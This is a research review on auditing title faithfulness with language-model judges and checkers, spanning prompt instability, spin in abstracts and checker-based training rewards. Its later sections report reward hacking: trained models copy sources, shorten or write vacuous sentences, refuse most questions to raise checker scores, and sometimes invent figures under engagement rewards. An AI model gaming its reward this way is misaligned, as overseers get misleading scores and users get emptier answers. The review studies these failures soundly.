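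Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of such judges and found that larger models weren't consistently better. Their results for GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen3 suggest that models trained to reason before answering have much less of the problem. Asking an ordinary model to reason isn't a reliable substitute. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its loss on science questions with random references rose from 49 to 66 points, while its losses with plausible references fell. A more explicit instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss on those science questions to 34 points.

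Judging a title is a different task because the judge gets a whole article instead of a short reference answer. An article usually explains why its claims are true, and few articles make claims as absurd as a random answer. The risk is probably greatest for research that contradicts a well-known fact. A judge might reject a faithful title about a surprising result, or accept a title that states the conventional view instead. The risk may be smaller for breaking news, since the judges followed the reference more closely on facts that change quickly.

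### Rewording the question

A language model's verdict on the same title can also change when the auditor rewords the instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues tested this with five models and 12 datasets in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). For each kind of judgment, they took an established prompt and had Claude 3 Opus write four versions with the same intended meaning. Human reviewers mostly agreed that the new prompts described the same task.

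Agreement among a model's verdicts across the five prompts averaged only 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Repeating one prompt five times gave 0.89, so randomness caused little of the variation. Human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

Groundedness, meaning whether an answer follows from the evidence, was the steadiest of the eight kinds of judgment in the main comparison. It was also the closest to faithfulness.

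| Judge | Agreement on groundedness | Average over all judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.42 |

An auditor could therefore expect more stable verdicts on support than on general quality, at least with a well-chosen model. Some of the instability on other judgments may also reflect real differences in meaning. For example, one prompt was about whether a response was understandable and its supposed equivalent was about whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", but a difficult text can be understandable without being easy.

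Changing the prompt could also change which of four AI systems came out ahead. The ranking changed in 43% of comparisons between prompts on one set of factual questions, but never on one set of conversations. Each ranking used only 100 examples, so systems of nearly equal quality could easily change places.

There is little evidence on newer models. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o and concluded that the problem persists in frontier models. But they reported how often the two models agreed, and two models can disagree even if neither changes its verdict when the prompt is reworded. None of the rewording studies in this section tested a decision model. Auditors write their own questions for those models, so they would have to test several wordings themselves.

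Subasic and colleagues suggest asking the question in several ways and combining the answers. The table shows how well different methods correlated with human scores on the three datasets that had those scores.

| Method | UPHELD | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average of five prompts | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score that more than half of the prompts gave | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
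| The same, or the average if there was no such score | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The third method seems best, but it leaves out every case in which no score won a majority of the votes. That happened in about 41% of cases on tasks with more than two possible scores. When the researchers used the average for those cases, the method's advantage over simple averaging disappeared on two of the three datasets. Voting therefore seems most useful for finding titles the judge is unsure about, so that a person can check them.

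For yes-or-no questions, the original prompt gave the same answer as the majority 94.7% of the time, and the researchers suggest that one prompt is usually enough. This may be too optimistic for an audit in which few titles are unsupported. If 5% of 1,000 titles are unsupported, a judge could change its verdict on all 50 and still reach 95% agreement. An auditor should therefore test different wordings on a sample with many unsupported titles, and compare the catch rate and keep rate for each wording.

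## Can overstatement of degree be measured in abstracts and science summaries?

Language models can usually tell which of two descriptions of the same results makes the stronger claim. Measuring how strong a claim the results justify is much harder, and the most ambitious attempt so far relies on labels from language models, with little checking by people. Many abstracts also seem to claim more than their papers support, so a summary can be faithful to an abstract and still mislead.

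### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

Many overstated titles are on topic and partly right, so a yes-or-no verdict suits them less well than it suits a wrong number. A strict checker would reject "Daily coffee may cut falls among people over 60", "Daily coffee cut falls among people over 60" and "Coffee prevents falls" alike, and an editor couldn't tell from its verdicts which to fix first. Two AI systems could also have the same share of rejected titles even if one drops an occasional "may" and the other claims cures.

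A checker's probability also doesn't measure how much a title overstates its source. A probability of 0.5 can mean that the title is slightly too strong, or that the checker failed to identify the source's claim.

### Comparing levels of causal strength

One way to measure overstatement is to grade the source and the title separately on the same scale, then compare the grades. Wright and Augenstein (2021) did this in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, using a four-step scale from earlier research.

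| Level | Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relation | Coffee has no link to falls among people over 60 |
| 1 | Correlation | People over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls |
| 2 | Conditional cause | Daily coffee may cut falls among people over 60 |
| 3 | Cause | Daily coffee cut falls among people over 60 |

A text exaggerates its source if its level is higher than the source's, and downplays it if its level is lower. The coffee report is at level 1, so titles at levels 2 and 3 exaggerate it.

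The scale covers only causal strength, so a title that drops "over 60" stays at level 1 and would pass. Level 0 is also a problem, because "Coffee has no effect on falls" can be a very strong claim. If a study was too small to detect an effect, that title would overstate the finding, but the scale could never class the title as an exaggeration.

Experts in two earlier projects had graded the main claims in health research and in press releases about it. Wright and Augenstein used this work to assemble 663 pairs of an abstract's main conclusion and the matching sentence in a press release. The press release exaggerated the conclusion in 144 pairs (22%), matched it in 406 (61%) and downplayed it in 113 (17%).

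They set aside 100 pairs for training and tested two approaches with the language model RoBERTa. In one, the model classified each pair directly. In the other, it graded the two sentences separately, and a simple rule compared the grades. Because labeled examples were scarce, they also gave the model a blank to fill in, using text of the form "Scientists claim A. Reporters claim B. The reporters' claims are ___". They trained it to fill the blank with words such as "mistaken" for exaggeration and "preliminary" for downplaying. They trained a third version on both tasks together.

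The table gives macro F1 in percent, averaged over the three labels.

| Training method | Judging pairs directly | Grading sentences, 200 examples | Grading sentences, 4,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29 | 49 | 59 |
| Filling in blanks | 39 | 57 | 60 |
| Filling in blanks, both tasks | 47 | 57 | 61 |

A model that always answered "same" would score about 25%, so ordinary training on pairs achieved almost nothing. Grading the sentences separately worked better, partly because a wrong grade can often still lead to the right answer. If the abstract is at level 0 and the press release is at a higher level, any grade above 0 for the press release gives the right answer. This approach also had an advantage because the test's correct labels came from comparing experts' grades in the same way.

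The models did best when both sentences reported correlations, or when a press release exaggerated a correlation. They had the most trouble distinguishing a conditional cause from a direct one, and they often failed when both sentences were directly causal. An auditor could therefore expect such a model to catch "linked to" becoming "cuts" more often than "may cut" becoming "cuts". RoBERTa is an old model, and a decision model that accepts ordered levels as answers might do better, but an auditor would have to test it on graded pairs.

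### Certainty, scope and sensationalism

Comparing the strength of two claims makes sense only if both are about the same finding. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei et al., 2022) presents a dataset of 6,000 pairs of findings, one from a paper and one from a news story or tweet, rated from 1 to 5 for how well their information matched. A standard text-similarity model was a poor guide to these ratings. It gave 0.88 out of 1 to two sentences about the sweetener erythritol that reported completely different findings. A title checker using such a model could compare a title with the wrong sentence of its source.

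In one of their examples, a finding changes in several ways at once. The paper reported that magnesium intake was associated with a reduced risk of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death. The news version was that magnesium-rich foods "may have health benefits", and the tweet version was that magnesium saves lives. Both versions are vaguer and broader than the paper, but only the news version is still cautious.

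Wührl and colleagues took 800 closely matched pairs from this dataset and had crowdworkers with relevant degrees label four features:

- the type of causal relation in each finding
- its certainty, on a four-point scale
- which finding in the pair was more general, if either
- how sensational each finding was, by picking the most and least sensational of four findings at a time

The table shows how often the reported version differed from the paper's.

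| Change | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Became a causal claim | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Became more certain | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| Became more general | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| Became less general | 28.5% | 16.5% |
| Became clearly more sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% |

Changes in scope and certainty were more common than the change from correlation to cause that most exaggeration detectors check for. But these rates are probably higher than in ordinary science reporting, because the researchers left out pairs with nearly identical wording.

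Noise in the labels may also have inflated the rates. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators was about 0.2 for causality, certainty and generality. The annotators labeled causality and certainty one finding at a time, so two sentences with the same meaning could easily get different labels. Wührl and colleagues combined several people's labels and gave more weight to reliable annotators, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

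These labels are too noisy for any model to match perfectly. The best trained models had a macro F1 of 57% on causality, 59% on certainty and 47% on which finding was more general. Each of these tasks had three possible labels. Predicted sensationalism scores correlated with the annotators' scores at 0.61. Language models given instructions and a few examples generally did worse, but the ones tested, such as Llama 2, are now obsolete.

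### RIGOURATE: checking claims against the whole paper

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure overstatement directly, on a continuous scale from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They compared claims in the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers with the evidence in the rest of each paper. The papers came from ICLR and NeurIPS, conferences that publish their peer reviews, and the researchers used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score.

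Eight language models, five of which could also process images, labeled the data as follows:

1. They decided which sentences in the abstract and introduction made original claims that were central to the paper's contribution. A majority vote selected 10,641 claims.
2. They picked out the sentences, figures and tables that supported each claim, again by majority vote. This gave about 27 pieces of supporting evidence per claim.
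3. Each model compared the claim with this evidence and gave it a score for overstatement.
4. The models scored the claim again with one of the paper's peer reviews added, and repeated this for each review.

The researchers trained their own models on the individual scores, and used the average score for each claim as the correct answer in testing.

The best trained model for finding evidence ranked a supporting passage at or near the top for most claims. But its top 20 passages included only 48% of all the supporting evidence, so an auditor who used it would often judge a claim on only part of the paper's evidence.

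A more serious problem is that the instructions asked for sentences that *support* the claim. In the coffee report, a model following them might select the sentence about fewer falls and leave out the most important one, the warning that the study can't show cause. The scoring models would then receive that warning only if a peer reviewer happened to mention the issue.

The table shows how well some models predicted the average scores. Concordance is 1 for perfect agreement and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when a model's scores are consistently too high or too low.

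| Model | Concordance | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.323 | 0.428 | 0.237 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, untrained | 0.347 | 0.360 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort, untrained | 0.493 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text | 0.529 | 0.593 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text and images | 0.578 | 0.649 | 0.153 |

Training made a small model better than the larger ones, and it improved further when it was also given figures and tables. Concordance is the most useful column here because InternVL3.5-38B had almost as small an average error as the best model but was much worse at telling overstated claims from sound ones.

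James and colleagues also had the trained model score four versions of a claim about how a language model's internal representations move during training. A cautious version, which said observations "suggest" movement toward the origin is one of several things going on, got 0.1. A version that called the movement "consistent" and added an effect the paper hadn't measured got 0.6. A version that claimed to "formally prove" the result got 0.85, because the evidence was experimental.

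These scores are sensible, but the test changed only the wording and kept the evidence fixed. The model might have reacted to the phrase "formally prove" regardless of the evidence. Across the whole dataset, higher-scoring claims contained more words like "guaranteed" and "completely". Separating the two explanations would require giving the model the same claim with different evidence. If the paper contained a formal proof, "formally prove" should score close to 0.

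### How far to trust labels from language models

The trained model's concordance of 0.578 measures its agreement with other language models, so it is only as meaningful as their labels. Two evaluators with PhD-level knowledge of the field also rated 30 claims from 1 to 5, and the agreement between their ratings and the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. This suggests the scores are informative, but 30 claims are very few to validate more than 10,000. The researchers also chose claims from across the whole range of scores, which makes agreement easier than on a typical sample with many borderline cases.

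Their other checks mostly test consistency. Leaving out any one of the eight models changed a claim's average score by only about 0.02 to 0.03, so no single model determines the results. Most of the models could still share the same mistake.

It is also unclear whether the peer reviews made the scores more accurate. Adding a review raised 73% of the scores below 0.3 and lowered 79% of those above 0.7. James and colleagues consider this a sign of better calibration, but extreme scores from a noisy measurement tend to move toward the middle when the measurement is repeated, so the same pattern could appear even if the reviews were useless. The models also agreed with one another more after reading reviews, but that might only be because they had read the same reviewer's opinion. Scoring the claims a second time without reviews would show how much of the change was noise.

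Bold wording can also lead a language model to rate a paper more highly instead of flagging it for overstatement. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites research in which AI reviewers gave papers higher ratings after their abstracts were rewritten to stress novelty or to overclaim. Those reviewers were rating quality, and a model told to look for overstatement should be less affected, but experiments on medical abstracts show that a model can recognize exaggeration and still be influenced by it.

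### Spin in abstracts of clinical trials

In medical research, *spin* means reporting that makes a treatment look better than the evidence shows. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, describe three main groups:

- misleading reporting, such as leaving out an outcome that didn't confirm the hypothesis
- unjustified interpretation, such as causal language that the study can't support
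- unjustified extrapolation, such as applying a result to a different population

Depending on the medical field, manual audits found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials that contained spin and 30 versions from which researchers had removed it. In one trial, the time before breast cancer progressed did not differ significantly between two treatments. The original abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the other, while the neutral version concluded that it was not more effective.

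When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 97%, while some models gave the same answer for almost every abstract. On 150 abstracts from other medical fields, the average was 60% and the best model got 77%. GPT-4o had written the neutral versions of these abstracts, so some of those versions may still have contained spin.

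The models also rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the abstracts with spin. In an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, the difference for human experts was 0.71 points. Even models that were good at detecting spin gave the treatments higher ratings because of it.

Some of this difference may be justified, because the neutral versions sometimes included disappointing results that the originals had left out, such as death rates, and a careful reader should respond to those. The comparison with human experts is more informative, since they judged the same pairs and changed their ratings much less.

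Telling a model whether the abstract contained spin reduced the difference from 3.38 to 1.94. Asking it to look for spin first and then rate the treatment, in one prompt, reduced the difference to 1.14. Asking a model to look for exaggeration in the source before it writes a summary may also help, although Yun and colleagues tested these prompts only on ratings.

They did have all 22 models write plain-language summaries of the abstracts. Three language models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin, so the summaries had passed the spin on, at least as judged by other language models. No people rated the summaries, and all 22 models date from early 2025 or before.

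Ajdovec and colleagues worked on the narrower task of detecting when a trial report replaces its planned main outcome with another one. They used open models with up to 8 billion parameters to decide whether a planned and a reported outcome matched. For example, "glycaemic control" matches a planned measurement of blood sugar, but "systolic BP" doesn't match "blood pressure" because systolic pressure is only part of blood pressure.

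A vote among three models judged whether the outcomes in 2,496 pairs matched, with 90% accuracy and an F1 of 78% for matches. Always answering "different" would have been 79% accurate. The published figures imply that the vote correctly identified about 93% of the mismatches and 79% of the matches. Fine-tuned BERT models had earlier reached an F1 of 87% to 90%, but on a version of the data that still contained duplicates.

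Comparing outcomes could reveal a kind of overstatement that entailment checkers can't detect, if the auditor knew what the researchers had planned to measure. Suppose a trial of coffee was designed to measure falls and found no effect, but coffee drinkers slept better. The title "Daily coffee improves sleep in trial of older people" might follow from the reported results, yet it would hide that coffee had no effect on the main outcome. However, the method assumes that someone has already extracted the outcomes from the text, and it covers only one kind of spin.

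### When the source overstates itself

Checking that a summary is faithful to its source won't catch spin that was already in the source. Suppose the abstract of the coffee study had claimed that daily coffee reduces falls, while the body of the paper warned that the study couldn't show cause. An AI system given only the abstract could write "Daily coffee cut falls among people over 60", and a checker that compared the title with the abstract would be right to accept it. The plain-language summaries in the spin experiment may have been faithful in the same way.

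Some evidence suggests that abstracts often make stronger claims than the papers they summarize. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly papers claimed their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion, using about 14,000 articles from eight journals published by MDPI. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

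Thelwall argues that the ratings needed no human check because the question was how a language model would interpret each section. That argument is reasonable for predicting what an AI system would learn from an abstract, but it doesn't show that the abstracts were wrong. Authors use the discussion to consider limitations and alternative explanations, so it will seem less certain than a short statement of the result.

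Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) stated conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class, instead of the models tested. In a hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools and conclude in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a journalist then writes in a headline that AI fails at it. Peters and Chin-Yee counted similar broadening in AI-written summaries, but here it is already in the source.

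A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified the abstracts. To correct for its mistakes, Gringras and Salahshoor independently coded a sample, and a language model helped settle their disagreements. A direct count in the 231 abstracts used for the correction gave almost the same share, 53.2%. The odds that an abstract made a class-level claim rose by about 23% a year.

The figure doesn't mean that half of the abstracts were false, since a result for one model may well hold for others. But the median paper had tested a model well behind the best available at the time, which makes a conclusion about AI in general particularly risky. These claims can exaggerate failures as well as successes. For example, "AI can't diagnose patients" overstates a poor result from one weak model.

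An auditor can catch overstatements copied from the abstract by checking titles against the full paper. If only the abstract is available, the check can show only that the title agrees with the abstract. If both are available, checking the title against each would also show whether the AI system introduced an overstatement or copied it.

### Abstracts written by AI

*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) compared AI-written abstracts with the originals, keeping the results fixed and varying only the writing. The researchers extracted the methods and results from 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR. A language model then wrote 30 new abstracts for each paper, in the style of characters ranging from a sleep-deprived PhD student to famous AI researchers. GPT-4o compared each original with the new versions and chose the one that made stronger claims.

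They turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength π. The probability that text A beats text B is

π_A / (π_A + π_B),

so a text with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. The final score is the logarithm of π.

Two thirds of the characters wrote abstracts that were, on average, stronger than the human originals, and Qiu and colleagues struggled to get the model to write cautiously. They take this as evidence that language models naturally tend to make bold claims. The evidence is suggestive, but they chose the characters by hand to cover a wide range of styles, so the two-thirds figure partly reflects their choices. Abstracts from a plain request would better show what most users get.

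They also estimated how much AI-written text was in the abstracts submitted for 2024 and 2025. The estimate was 20.9% for the tenth of papers with the strongest claims and 9.0% for the tenth with the weakest. They found almost no AI text in human-written abstracts from earlier years, however bold they were, so bold writing alone doesn't seem to raise the estimate. But authors who like to make bold claims may also be more willing to use AI.

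The paper's abstract makes a stronger causal claim than this evidence supports. It describes the rise in strong claims since 2023 as "largely driven by" AI writing tools, while the results section calls the rise "more consistent with" their use than with a change in authors' behavior. An AI system that summarized only the abstract would probably repeat the causal claim.

The comparisons seem fairly reliable. GPT-4o made the same choice as the majority of human judges, who all had computer science degrees, for 88.4% of 69 pairs of abstracts. Asking the model to rate overclaiming directly from 1 to 10, given the methods and results, was less informative because most ratings were 2 or 3.

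However, a comparison can't show where overstatement begins. If two abstracts describe the same results and one makes a stronger claim, either the stronger one overstates the results or the weaker one understates them. To use this method on titles, an auditor could have an AI system write titles of increasing strength for each source, and have a person mark the strongest one that the source supports. A model could then check whether a new title makes a stronger claim than the marked one.

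## Can a checker serve as a training reward for faithful writing?

Training a model on an entailment checker's score can make its summaries much more faithful. In the first full test, it doubled the share of one-sentence news summaries that people judged fully supported. But the score also rises when a model copies its source, writes less or gives almost no information, and models learn these shortcuts quickly during training. A method published in 2026 prevents the shortcuts in long answers, but it would reject some of the best titles if applied to them unchanged.

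### Rewarding attention

Publishers already have an obvious reward for titles, which is how many people click on them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this kind of training with social-media posts about news articles:

1. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote two posts about each of 1,024 articles. Its instructions were to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".
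2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different personalities. Each reader saw only the two posts, commented on them and chose one.
3. Training made the post that most readers chose more probable. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

El and Zou then had the models write posts about 1,024 other articles, and GPT-4o checked each post for numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the article. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80.

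The paper's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation with a 7.5% gain in engagement. Both figures come from one model, Qwen3-8B, trained with text feedback. The first is the relative increase in the share of its posts with unsupported numbers, which rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. The second comes from simulated readers, who preferred the trained model's posts to the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons, 7.5 points above an even split.

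The same training lowered the rate for the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 7.78% to 5.53%. Across two models, two training methods and two kinds of simulated audience, unsupported numbers became more common in three of the eight combinations and less common in five. This is weak evidence that rewarding attention generally leads to invented figures. However, the check would have missed most overstatements. A post that turned a correlation into a cause could attract readers and would still pass if its numbers were right.

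### How training on a checker's score works

A checker can replace the simulated readers. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning, each round of training works like this:

1. The model writes several outputs for the same source.
2. The checker scores each output.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the output's *advantage*.
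4. It adjusts the model so that outputs with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.
5. A penalty, usually called a KL penalty, limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, so that it doesn't forget how to write normally.

The table applies this to four titles for the report on coffee and falls, with made-up scores.

| Title | Score | Advantage |
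|---|---|---|
| Researchers studied coffee and older people | 0.99 | +0.89 |
| People over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | 0.96 | +0.81 |
| Daily coffee cut falls among people over 60 | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| 1,120 people over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | 0.05 | −1.60 |

Training raises the probability of the vague title the most and barely lowers that of the causal title. In a group with more wrong numbers, the causal title would score above average, and training would make it more probable.

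The main alternative is to learn from preference pairs. In direct preference optimization (DPO), someone collects pairs of outputs before training and labels the better one in each. Training then raises the probability of the better output relative to the other. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a checker with badly scaled scores can still be useful if it ranks outputs well. Because the pairs are fixed, they can't correct bad habits that the model develops during training. Reinforcement learning scores new outputs in every round, but that also gives the model more opportunities to exploit the checker's flaws.

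### An entailment reward for one-sentence summaries

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarize BBC articles in one sentence, a task close to writing titles. In XSum, the usual training data for this task, each article's opening sentence serves as a summary of the rest. These sentences often contain details that appear nowhere else in the article, so models trained on them learn to add unsupported details.

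The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter model of this kind. Its reward combined the logarithm of an entailment model's probability that the article supported the summary with a drift penalty. They used two strengths of penalty. Three people then rated each system's summaries of 100 articles. The automatic measures in the table cover the whole test set.

| | Starting model | Trained, weaker drift penalty | Trained, stronger drift penalty |
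|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Supported, according to the entailment model | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Captured the important content | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Words that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |

Human judgments confirmed the improvement. With the weaker drift penalty, the share of summaries that people accepted rose by 29 points, almost as much as the share the entailment model accepted. A simpler use of the same model, removing unsupported summaries from the training data, brought the share people accepted to only 31.3%.

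But the reward was a poor measure of the summaries' faithfulness. The entailment model accepted nearly all of them, while people rejected more than 40%. Most of the remaining errors were small additions such as names, numbers, places and job titles. For example, one summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. Training on the entailment model's score could not remove most of these errors because the model had accepted them. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied partly on facts learned in its own training.

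The trained model also wrote shorter summaries and used more of the article's vocabulary, though a measure of verbatim copying stayed low. The researchers examined 60 cases in which a revision during training changed the entailment model's verdict, usually from unsupported to supported. The revision left out a detail in 27 cases and replaced a detail with something broader in 13, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

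People rated the trained models' summaries as more concise and better at capturing the important content, so losing some detail seems to have helped. In a title, however, the lost detail may be a qualifier. Dropping "over 60" from the coffee title shortens it but extends the claim to everyone, and the reward discourages this only if the checker detects the change in scope.

The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, went much further and raised its reward by writing summaries half as long as the references. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that a model raises its reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure.

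### Why a faithfulness reward pays for copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied longer answers that models write from retrieved passages. Their basic reward was the share of an answer's sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B classified as supported. They called a sentence *copied* if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words taken verbatim from the passages, and *authored* otherwise.

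Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which a share ρ is copied. If the checker supports a share s_c of the copied sentences and s_a of the authored ones, it supports nρs_c + n(1 − ρ)s_a sentences in total. Dividing by n gives the reward:

R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

If the checker supports copied sentences more often than authored ones, the reward rises with every sentence that a model copies instead of writing. On a set of factual questions called ASQA, the checker supported 95.8% of the sentences that the model Qwen3.5-9B copied and 84.7% of those it wrote itself. If the model copies 30% of its sentences, its reward is

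0.847 + 0.3 × (0.958 − 0.847) = 0.880.

If the model copies 80% of its sentences from the source, the reward is 0.936, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable. Copying more is much easier than getting the same reward while still copying only 30%, which would require the model to halve the share of its own sentences that are unsupported, from 15.3% to about 7.4%.

The gap partly reflects a real difference in accuracy. Human annotators of RAGTruth, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the reward would favor copying even if the checker made no mistakes. Checkers' bias toward familiar wording probably adds to this. Among authored sentences, the checker marked as supported 91.4% of the third that most resembled a sentence in the passages and 74.8% of the third that resembled one least.

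### Each penalty created a new problem

The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B performed on ASQA after Pham and colleagues trained it on this reward in different ways. A *vacuous* sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column gives the share of expected short answers that appeared in the model's response.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
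|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO without a drift penalty | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| The same, plus a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO achieved an almost perfect reward, but the answers were much worse. After training, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying can't explain the whole increase in reward, because at the original support rates, an answer made up entirely of copied sentences would score only 95.8. The model must also have become more selective about what it included, and its answers shrank by about four fifths.

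The drift penalty kept the copy share close to its original level, but the answers became vaguer and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty wouldn't solve this, because keeping the model closer to its starting point would reduce the genuine improvement along with the shortcuts.

The copy penalty subtracted points in proportion to how much of the answer was copied, just enough that a copied sentence would score no higher than one the model wrote itself. The model copied much less, but it refused to answer nearly two thirds of the questions.

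DPO also increased copying, raising the model's copy share to 44.9% even when the two answers in each training pair had nearly the same copy share. An auditor therefore can't rule out copying just because a developer used preference pairs instead of reinforcement learning.

With plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, but its responses contained only 0.5% of the expected answers.

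### Giving credit to single sentences

GRPO also works poorly on long answers because it gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied from the source, and another has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence. If the score is the share of supported sentences, the first answer scores 1 and the second 2/3. GRPO will then encourage the copied sentence in the first answer and discourage the two good sentences in the second.

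Pham and colleagues replaced this with *authored-sentence credit*. A sentence gets credit only if it passes three tests:

- It is authored, not copied.
- It is not vacuous, meaning that the checker doesn't accept it when given only the question.
- The checker gives it a probability p of more than 0.5 when given the passages.

A sentence that passes gets a credit of 1 − ln p / ln 0.5. The credit is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.26 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. The method then calculates each sentence's advantage by comparing it with all the sentences in the group of answers. In the example above, if the checker is certain about the supported sentences, the four good sentences each have an advantage of about +0.7, and the copied and unsupported ones each have about −1.4.

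The researchers trained four models and tested each on five sets of questions. The next table shows averages over these sets for two of the models. A different model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether authored sentences were unsupported, and a checker not used in training counted the supported ones. The "simple sentence reward" also compares sentences but gives full credit to any sentence the checker marks as supported, even if it is copied or vacuous.

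| Model and reward | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| Share of supported sentences | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Simple sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| Authored-sentence credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38.0% | 4.7% |
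| Share of supported sentences | 12.5% | 1.10 | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Simple sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.04 | 42.6% | 4.0% |
| Authored-sentence credit | 10.9% | 1.57 | 24.8% | 0.7% |

Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, authored-sentence credit cut the rate of unsupported authored sentences by a median of 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported ones. It never increased copying, vacuous sentences or refusals. Two AI judges rated the trained models' answers about as good as the untrained models' answers.

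Its advantage over the simple sentence reward is mainly that models write more and copy less. The two methods had similar error rates, and on Qwen3.5-4B the simple reward had the lower one (4.5% versus 5.4%). Pham and colleagues count an increase of more than three points in copy share as a failure, and the simple reward often exceeded this limit only slightly. A reader who accepts a little more copying might reasonably see less difference between the two methods.

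Human annotators confirmed the improvement but found it smaller than Gemma did. On one question set, two annotators judged 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's authored sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a reduction of about a quarter. Gemma's verdicts on the same question set implied a 38% reduction.

The method also led models to answer many questions that the passages didn't cover, because it gives no reward for refusals. On those questions, an AI judge usually preferred the untrained model's refusal.

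### What would carry over to titles

A title is a single sentence, so the method's sentence-by-sentence comparison would be no different from comparing whole titles. The tests for copying and vacuous sentences would matter more, but neither suits titles in its current form.

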